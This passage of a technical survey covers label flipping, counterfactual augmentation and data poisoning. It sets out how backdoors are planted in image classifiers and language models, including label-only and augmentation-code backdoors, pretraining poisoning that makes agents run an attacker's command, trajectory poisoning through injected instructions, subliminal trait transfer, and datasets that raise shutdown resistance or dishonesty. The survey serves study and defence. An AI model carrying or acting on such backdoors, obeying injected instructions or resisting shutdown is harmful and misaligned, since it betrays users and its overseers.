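When a file of film reviews contains two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, the file alone rarely shows why. An annotator may have misread one of them, or an attacker may have flipped its label. A training program may have swapped labels at random to stop the model from memorising them, and somebody may then have saved the result. Or an editor may have rewritten one review to reverse its opinion, in which case both labels are correct.

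Honest mistakes are common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. Mistakes are most likely where classes are hard to tell apart. According to *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023), such errors may shift a model's decisions near the boundary between two classes but won't ruin the model. An attacker can instead flip the labels of easy, typical examples.

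Label noise can also be deliberate and useful. *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019) describes a program that flips some labels afresh in every epoch. This improved classification when the training set already contained wrong labels, and it did less harm than constant noise. A model can memorise a fixed wrong label, but not one that keeps changing. If somebody saves the labels from a single epoch, the noise becomes fixed and the file is just a dataset with wrong labels.

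### Editing a text until its label changes

In counterfactual augmentation, an editor changes an input just enough to change its true label, then saves it with the new label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to do this with film reviews. The new text had to fit the opposite label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. An invented example shows how this differs from label flipping:

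| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Parent example | The horror film was dull, and I left early. | Negative |
| Counterfactual | The horror film was gripping, and I stayed to the end. | Positive |
| Flipped label | The horror film was dull, and I left early. | Positive |

Suppose ten training reviews mention horror and eight of them are negative. A model can then use "horror" as a shortcut for "negative". If editors write a counterfactual for each review, the set contains ten positive and ten negative horror reviews, and the word no longer predicts the label. Flipping three of the negative labels would also balance the word, at five each, but it would train the model to treat some negative reviews as positive.

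Kaushik and colleagues trained a small text network on original reviews. It classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones, so it had relied heavily on clues that the editors left unchanged. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on rewritten ones. BERT, a larger pretrained model, classified the rewritten reviews more accurately than the small network when both were trained only on originals. But in another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 30 points on edited sentences.

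Counterfactual labels need checking too. The researchers rejected about 2% of the rewritten reviews because the opinion hadn't changed or the text was spam. For the sentence pairs, three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Edits can also be too narrow. If editors change only a few of the features that determine the label, the model may fail to learn the others, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser versions, which beat hand-edited ones in some settings.

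### When the picture changes but the label doesn't

Adversarial training can make the opposite mistake, because it keeps the parent's label on every perturbed copy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a change within the budget can alter the right answer. They studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that people see a different class while the model's answer stays the same. For an input *x* with label *y*, the smallest change that does this to people is

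$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here *O* is the label people would give, Δ is the change and ⊥ means they recognise no class. If the budget ε is at least ε\*(*x*), a changed copy of *x* can belong to another class, and the training program will save that copy under the old label.

Suppose growers call a tomato ripe if its first colour reading is above 0.45. The tomato from the sorting machine has a reading of 0.50, so its ε\* is 0.05. With a budget of 0.03, projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers the reading to 0.47, and the tomato is still ripe. With a budget of 0.08, the reading falls to 0.42, and the program labels an unripe tomato "ripe". For a tomato that starts at 0.46, even a budget of 0.03 is too large, because it lowers the reading to 0.43. A single budget for the whole dataset can therefore be safe for most examples but too large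 for those near a boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits, for which published defences used budgets as large as 0.4. They asked 40 people to label altered digits, and counted a digit's class as changed if at least 70% chose the same new label. An automated method changed the class of 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%. A valid mathematical proof guaranteed one model at least 87% accuracy at 0.4, assuming that altered digits kept their original labels, but the model agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits.

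Budgets for colour photographs are usually much smaller. Still, Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another in which changes of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the class intact, so testing a budget with noise isn't enough. It is better to show people the perturbed copies without the parents' labels. Even a small budget doesn't remove the problem entirely, since digit models trained with budgets below 0.1 still did worse on these examples than an undefended model.

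### Random flips and chosen flips

Random flips often do little damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels on 8,000 handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 2.40, 4.15 and 7.05 percentage points of accuracy, respectively. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the error of a support vector machine, another standard classifier, stayed near 1% on digits with up to 30% of labels flipped at random.

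Label flips that an attacker chooses carefully do much more damage. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu flipped each label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, kept the most damaging flip and repeated the search. Flipping 20% of the labels this way multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 on three datasets. They used only 100 training examples and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier, so this is close to a worst case. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), 20 well-chosen flips among 200 artificial examples raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

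Finding the most damaging set of label flips is generally intractable, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes, but for some models a defender can calculate how many flips a single prediction would withstand. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) works out how far each flip could narrow the gap between two classes' scores, then adds up the largest effects until the gap closes. If the gap is 1.0 and the largest effects are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, closing it takes at least three flips.

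Deep networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so many cleaning methods treat a high loss early in training as a sign of a bad label. Zhang and colleagues chose which labels to flip so that this check would fail. They tended to flip the labels on clusters of typical examples, and the network learned the wrong labels first. All eleven noise-resistant training methods they tested did much worse as a result.

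### A backdoor made only of labels

Most backdoors require the attacker to put a trigger into some training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted one by changing labels alone, which a group of colluding crowd workers could do. Their method, FLIP, has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that carry the trigger, and saves its weights at many points along the way.
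2. A program searches for labels on the clean images that would push the weights in the same direction as the triggered images did.
3. The attacker flips the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class.

For the search, the program starts from saved weights θₖ. One training step on triggered images gives θₖ₊₁, and one on clean images with the candidate labels gives φₖ₊₁. The program adjusts the labels to reduce

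$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\varphi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$

which is zero if both steps lead to the same weights. The victim then trains on clean images and never sees the trigger. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-32, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger:

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Accuracy on clean images | Trucks with trigger classed as deer |
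|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% |

Choosing the images at random took roughly ten times as many flips. With 1,000 flips, the attack succeeded only 48.0% of the time on VGG-19, an older network, and 21.2% of the time with a three-pixel trigger. It was also weaker when the attacker knew only some of the training images.

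Jha and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. A student trained on clean images did not pick up an ordinary backdoor from its teacher, but it did pick one up when the labels were optimised to implant it. Labels can therefore introduce a backdoor even when the developer controls every image.

### When the flips fall in one small class

Errors in one class cannot lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test set. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a preprint posted in February 2026, tested what this allows an attacker to hide. The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled randomly chosen trucks as cars and trained a small network:

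| Trucks relabelled | Share of all recordings | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classed as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | About 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed the labels of roughly 26% of them. In a variant, Dahme also added a trigger to those 48 recordings, but the model failed on trucks without the trigger just as often as on trucks with it.

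The exact figures deserve some caution. The last row has more flips than there were trucks. If the clean model recognised trucks, misclassifying nearly every one should lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy didn't change with 48 flips. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so the clean model may not have been good at recognising trucks. Dahme also tested only one network, with three random starts. The limit on overall accuracy is simple arithmetic, though, and doesn't depend on these results.

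*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports another experiment, in which flipped labels had a measurable effect only above a threshold. When 56 or 113 of the 1,134 attack records were relabelled as harmless, the detector still caught every attack. When 170 were relabelled, or 15% of the class, it missed 38.7%. The share of each class that was flipped is therefore more informative than the share of the whole dataset. For the FLIP backdoor, Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on images of trucks. That is 26% of all the trucks in CIFAR-10, although the flips made up only 3% of the dataset.

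A confusion matrix, which shows how often a model gives each answer for each true class, would expose Dahme's attack as long as nobody had also flipped the test labels. It wouldn't expose FLIP's backdoor unless the test images contained the trigger.

### Checking the labels

The most direct check is double annotation, where two people label the same example without seeing each other's answers. Checking a random 5% of Dahme's training recordings would turn up two or three of the 48 flips, which would look like ordinary mistakes. Checking every recording labelled "truck" would find none of them, because the flipped recordings are now labelled "car".

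Agreement rates can reveal a careless or hostile annotator, but only if somebody calculates them for each class. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 recordings, marking all 20 trucks as cars and getting everything else right. Their agreement with an accurate colleague is 98% overall and 0% on trucks. If the colleague colludes by giving the same wrong labels, agreement is 100% both overall and on trucks. Assigning pairs at random makes this less likely. If a tenth of the annotators collude, only about 1% of pairs will consist of two colluders.

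*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a method that uses a model to look for wrong labels. The method trains the model on part of the data and uses it to predict labels for the rest, so that no example helps to judge its own label. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives to the class over all examples with that label, and uses this average as the class's threshold. If an image labelled "car" scores above the threshold for "truck", the method may flag it as a mislabelled truck.

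The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, whereas an attacker picks individual examples. It can also miss many honest errors. On the scanned documents, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the errors that the reviewers had found. It also flags examples that people don't find difficult. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), human annotators had all agreed on more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 images it flagged.

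In nearest-neighbour relabelling, Paudice and colleagues gave each example the most common label among the examples most similar to it if that label's share reached a threshold. With 20% of labels flipped, this returned the error to about its level with clean labels on two of their three datasets and close to it on the third. The method slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and they needed a small trusted dataset to choose the number of neighbours. They left colluding flips, where poisoned examples support each other, to future work.

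This method is especially unreliable for small classes. Suppose a dataset has only four trucks and the program looks at ten neighbours of each example. Each truck has at most three other trucks among its neighbours, so if the other seven are cars, the program wrongly relabels all four trucks as cars, even though it was meant to undo label flipping.

Dey and Islam found that detecting flipped labels depends heavily on how similarity between images is measured. They scored every CIFAR-10 image by how many of its neighbours had a different label, then calculated how often a flipped image scored higher than an unflipped one. For a backdoor that turned dogs into cats, the figure was 0.546, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, when they measured similarity with the poisoned model's features. It rose to 0.967 when they used DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels.

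A good detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam also tested a method that compares each image with the average of every class. On the dog-to-cat backdoor, confident learning had a slightly better detection score, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 images and the researchers retrained the model, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-average method. The class-average method caught only 1.4% of the flips when the attacker knew about it and tried to avoid it. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 very well, so these results may not carry over to medical scans or factory parts.

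### Flipped preferences in language models

Developers also train language models on preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt an annotator preferred. Flipping one means swapping the preferred answer with the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers from these pairs, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If *r* is the score, the usual assumption is that an annotator prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability

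$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,z))}}$$

for prompt *x*. A swapped label therefore trains the reward model to score the worse answer higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a compromised training platform that flips the labels only on preference pairs about one topic, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies how an attacker could steer a model with as few label flips as possible.

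*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows why this choice can be easier than it looks. For a simplified kind of model trained with DPO, flipping a pair changes its gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Let *d* be the difference between the two answers' features, τ a fixed training setting, *m* how strongly the model currently favours the labelled answer, and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). The gradient is −σ(−*m*)τ*d* before the flip and σ(*m*)τ*d* after it. Since σ(*m*) and σ(−*m*) add up to 1, the change is τ*d*. An attacker can therefore calculate each flip's effect in advance and look for a small set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. By contrast, an attacker who can only add new pairs may need a number proportional to the dataset's size, according to a proof the paper cites.

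*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flips, including flips an attacker chooses. Preference labels are harder to check by hand than truck labels, because two honest annotators can prefer different answers. A reviewer has a better chance of noticing swaps if they calculate agreement separately for each topic, since an overall rate can hide them.

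## How a backdoor can hide in data that looks correct

The simplest image backdoor uses a small patch in one corner as its trigger. The attacker stamps the patch on some randomly chosen training pictures and labels them all "bird". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) presented this attack in *BadNets* as a risk of paying someone else to train a network.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000. To show how a reviewer could catch the attack, they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to calculate the loss on every image in a set with 100 poisoned ones. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would usually contain one or none. A reviewer would easily notice these 20 because they were pictures of other things labelled "bird", all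 with the same patch.

FLIP, the label-only backdoor, needs no patch in the training images but still depends on wrong labels, so an attacker who expects a label check needs a different kind of poison, with labels that look correct.

### Making a correctly labelled picture hard to learn

The obvious fix is to stamp the patch only on pictures that really show birds. Turner and colleagues tried this and it mostly failed. Even with the patch on a quarter of a class's images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The model can recognise a bird by its shape and feathers, so it has little reason to use the patch. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise:

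1. The attacker picks a target class and takes some training images that belong to it.
2. The attacker runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image to raise the loss of a separate crafting model.
3. The attacker stamps the trigger on the perturbed image and keeps the original label.
4. The victim trains on the whole set. The perturbed images now contain features of other classes, so the model relies on the trigger to fit their labels.
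5. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of something else, and the model answers with the target class.

The second step is the same calculation that Fowl and colleagues used to ruin whole training sets. A few images perturbed this way barely change a model's accuracy, but the trigger makes them useful to an attacker.

A classifier with two features illustrates why the perturbation matters so much. The first feature is the picture's content, +1 for a bird and −1 for a plane, with a learned weight of 3. The second is the trigger, 1 if present and 0 if absent, with a weight of 0 so far. A positive score means "bird". An ordinary bird with the trigger scores 3, so its loss is close to zero, and one training step of size 0.1 raises the trigger's weight by only 0.005. If the perturbation changes the content feature to −1, the picture scores −3 and the same step raises the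 trigger's weight by 0.095.

The clean pictures keep the content weight near 3, so the classifier can fit the perturbed bird only by raising the trigger's weight above 3. With that weight, it also labels a plane with the trigger as a "bird".

Turner and colleagues limited the overall size of each perturbation rather than the change to any one value. A perturbation at this limit would change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly, but PGD can concentrate the change in fewer pixels. All the images they inspected at this setting still matched their labels. They used adversarially trained models to craft the perturbations because such models tend to produce changes that resemble another class.

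With 75 poisoned images (1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change unless every image in a class was poisoned. In that case, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified images of that class that lacked it, which an ordinary test would reveal.

A black-and-white patch looks odd in a photograph, so the researchers also tried a fainter one that changed pixel values by only 16 levels. The faint patch required about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. An attacker can poison the training data with the faint patch and later trigger the backdoor with a bold one. Wherever the faint patch worked more than 20% of the time, the bold patch worked almost every time.

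Ordinary augmentation was an unreliable defence. Random crops and flips made a trigger patch in one corner nearly useless, but they strengthened the attack when the attacker put the patch in all four corners. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the real task harder and so encourages the model to use the trigger.

Their measurements support the explanation. The poisoned images had losses as low as those of clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but their loss stayed high throughout training when it was removed, so the model had not learned to recognise them by their content. The attacker doesn't need the victim's architecture or exact data. Perturbations crafted on a very different network, trained on another dataset with the same classes, gave a weaker attack, but it still clearly beat adding the trigger to unperturbed bird images.

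### When the augmentation code inserts the pattern

In the attack by Turner and colleagues, the attacker has to get altered files into the dataset. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses the augmentation function instead. Developers often take these functions from open-source libraries without reading the code. An attacker can publish a malicious version of a popular function, and a vendor could include one in a preprocessing tool.

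They built three versions. The best results for each were:

| Augmentation | What the malicious version does | Labels | Dataset | Clean accuracy: normal → attacked | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns some images by 45° and relabels them | Changed | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% → 94.66% | 100% |
| Image generator | Turns some handwritten 1s into 0s with a trigger | Kept | MNIST digits | 99.25% → 83.30% | 99.65% |
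| AugMix | Chooses its "random" settings to imitate a backdoor | Kept | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% → 79.10% | 95.77% |

In the rotation attack, the trigger is a change that people expect an augmentation function to make, and only the labels are wrong. The code can be harmless, because the attacker trained the malicious behaviour into the generator's weights. But the attack lowered accuracy by 16 points on a very easy task, so most developers would notice that something had gone wrong.

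The AugMix version is the hardest to see. Genuine AugMix applies random chains of simple changes to a picture and blends the results with the original. The malicious function also trains a stand-in model alongside the victim's. For each batch *B*, it calculates the gradient that a batch *B*′ with triggers and wrong labels would produce. It then searches for AugMix settings *a* that give nearly the same gradient on correctly labelled pictures:

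$$\min_a\; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(B') - \nabla_\theta L(A_a(B)) \rVert$$

Here *A*ₐ(*B*) is the batch after augmentation with those settings. FLIP matches training steps in much the same way, but it chooses labels rather than augmentation settings. In the augmentation attack, every label is right, and every picture is one that genuine AugMix could have produced. The trigger never appears in the victim's training data. After Rance and colleagues trained a network normally for ten epochs, ten malicious batches were enough to plant the backdoor. However, the search takes noticeable time, and anyone who reads the code carefully could find it.

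In all three cases, the function changes copies of the data in memory during training, after the program has read the files. The files on disk keep their original contents, labels and hashes, so a reviewer can inspect every one and find no poison. Saving the augmented batches would expose the relabelled rotations and the 0s labelled "1", but not the AugMix attack.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining

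In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. The text serves as its own label, so a reviewer has no separate label to compare with the content.

Souly and colleagues studied this stage in their 250-document experiment, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each configuration. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 documents the trigger caused a rise of more than 200 at every model size.

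They found the same pattern when they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and their share of the data hardly mattered. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

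More complex behaviours may need more than 250 documents. These documents end in gibberish, so they would look strange to anyone who opened one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

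*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois (UIUC), Anthropic and elsewhere, tests a backdoor meant to cause more dangerous behaviour. The aim was to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands, issue one that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

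An attacker can write the poison as demonstrations or declarations. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which an assistant reacts to the trigger as the attacker wants. Declarations are ordinary technical documents, such as notes on a software change, that state the rule linking the trigger to that reaction as a fact. In one comparison, declarations worked far better, and they have no conversation format that a filter could look for.

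The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string of characters has to reach the agent somehow, for instance through a web page it reads. An ordinary string, such as a company name in a file path, can already be on the victim's computer. The results for declarations, after all the clean training, were:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger: one sample | Ordinary trigger: any of 32 | Rare trigger: one sample | Rare trigger: any of 32 |
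|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The reported 92.7% success rate counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command. That is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but a single attempt with the largest model succeeded about half the time. With the rare trigger, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. If every attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

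Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the command in response to a standard set of clean requests, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests.

The 0.1% rate was a large amount of poison, though, at about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. The researchers tested lower rates only with the rare trigger and with one training run each. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Success at the 0.1% rate rose with model size, but the largest model tested is far smaller than current commercial ones. Results also varied a lot between runs. The 51.9% for the middle model with the ordinary trigger is an average over runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

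Clean post-training can remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean data then deactivated it. The clean preferences in that experiment were about harmlessness, so they were directly relevant to the planted behaviour. In the agent experiment, nothing in the clean data contradicted the planted rule, which may be why the rule lasted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't count on clean training to remove it.

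### Poisoned agent trajectories

Developers also train agents on trajectories, which are records of what an agent observed and did at each step of a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studies three ways to poison this process. A vendor can supply poisoned trajectories, or a published base model can already contain a backdoor. The newest route is through the environment where the developer collects data. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the developer's own teacher agent follows them, and the data-collection program saves the resulting trajectory as a training example.

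All three routes worked. A small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. In one test of the environment route, 200 of 4,000 collected examples were poisoned. Four guardrail models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, and one method that inspects a model's weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft have since warned of similar risks to coding agents in *Trained to betray* (2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

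When an attacker poisons a trajectory through the environment, the developer's own agent still produces it on the developer's own machines. A record of only the agent and the machines would be accurate, but it would not show the poisoning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the attacks described so far, someone inserts a pattern or a rule into the data. But a model can pass a trait to another model through data that contains neither. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls. They had this "teacher" generate unrelated data, such as number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on what remained.

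Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 student models trained on numbers named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Harmful behaviour passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers themselves could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

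The data can pass a content check and still change the model. This is not strictly a backdoor, because the trait appears without a trigger.

A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this can happen. Its output about numbers is *u* + *v*, and its output about owls is *u*. Both weights start at 0. Raising *u* to 1 creates a teacher whose outputs about numbers and owls are both 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 then trains only on the teacher's output about numbers. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so *u* ends at 0.5. The student's output about owls therefore rises to 0.5, although the student never trained on owls. If the output about owls depended only on a third weight, the same training would not have changed it.

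Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In their experiments, traits did not reliably pass between models with different origins. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that teacher and student need the "same (or behaviourally matched)" base models for traits to pass.

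Other conditions for subliminal learning may be stricter than they first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when the whole model was fine-tuned.

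The effect also depended on context. In one case, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when given the same standard opening instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them. That was not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. The instructions therefore worked rather like an accidental trigger.

These results suggest that number sequences are an unreliable way to attack a model. They may not hold for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one tiny training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after full training.

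### What happens when people filter the data

Later experiments used more realistic text. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a teacher model with a trait paraphrased ordinary sentences. Student models trained on the paraphrases picked up the trait, even though the researchers had checked that the meaning was unchanged and removed any hints of the trait.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) went further and passed preferences between different families of models. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then had a language model check the rest three times. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. Student models trained on it still developed the preference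 in most combinations of teacher, student and target.

They then tested eleven defences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after some of them:

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filter that knows the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
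| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The filter in the middle column was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the target, which a real defender would not know. It still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. No defence worked consistently, though paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate that result.

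Draganov and colleagues tested the attack mostly on fully poisoned datasets, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. Unlike in the 250-document experiment, success depended on the poisoned share of the data. At 40% poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Open-ended questions, which allow the teacher more varied answers, transmitted the preference much better than questions with few reasonable answers.

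The researchers did manage to add a trigger by combining questions rephrased by a pro-Reagan model with answers from a pro-Catholicism model. Half of the final dataset was clean. Student models trained on this dataset favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and filtering and paraphrasing did not remove the effect. Swapping the two models' roles worked much worse.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models picked up a tendency towards destructive actions from a teacher agent's trajectories. A language-model filter removed 1 of 1,200 trajectories, which did not reduce the tendency. But when a teacher was destructive only in response to a trigger, its students did not inherit the behaviour. That teacher was trained on fewer destructive examples, so its destructive tendency may have been weaker.

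Even data that nobody has tampered with can affect a model in ways its content doesn't suggest. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that each made a model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Some of the effects may be small, since a dataset only had to make the behaviour measurably more common, with at least three test answers showing it.

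Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict how training on a dataset would affect a model. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues also cite a real case in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

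## Deciding whether a set of examples is augmentation or poisoning

There are four ways to test whether a dataset is poisoned: by its effect on the model, by its maker's intent, by whether its labels are right, and by whether the people in charge of training agreed to the change. All four give the same answer in easy cases, such as when an intruder stamps a trigger on pictures and mislabels them. But they can disagree. One business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest although nobody had tampered with it, so it was poisoned if judged by effect but not if judged by intent. Each test also gets some cases badly wrong.

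### Four tests and where they fail

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues supports the intent test. It defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage, but says that adversarial training "augments" the training data with correctly labeled adversarial examples. These passages are consistent if an adversary is someone who works against the developer, though the glossary doesn't define the word. The glossary does define label flipping as something an adversary does, so wrong labels are an attack if a saboteur added them, but noise if an annotator made them by mistake.

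Treating identical files differently makes practical sense when one contains a tired annotator's mistakes and the other a saboteur's. The annotator will probably make the same kinds of mistake next month, so a filter tuned to them will keep working, but a saboteur can read about the filter and choose label flips that get past it. Anyone who discovers sabotage also has to find out what else the saboteur could access.

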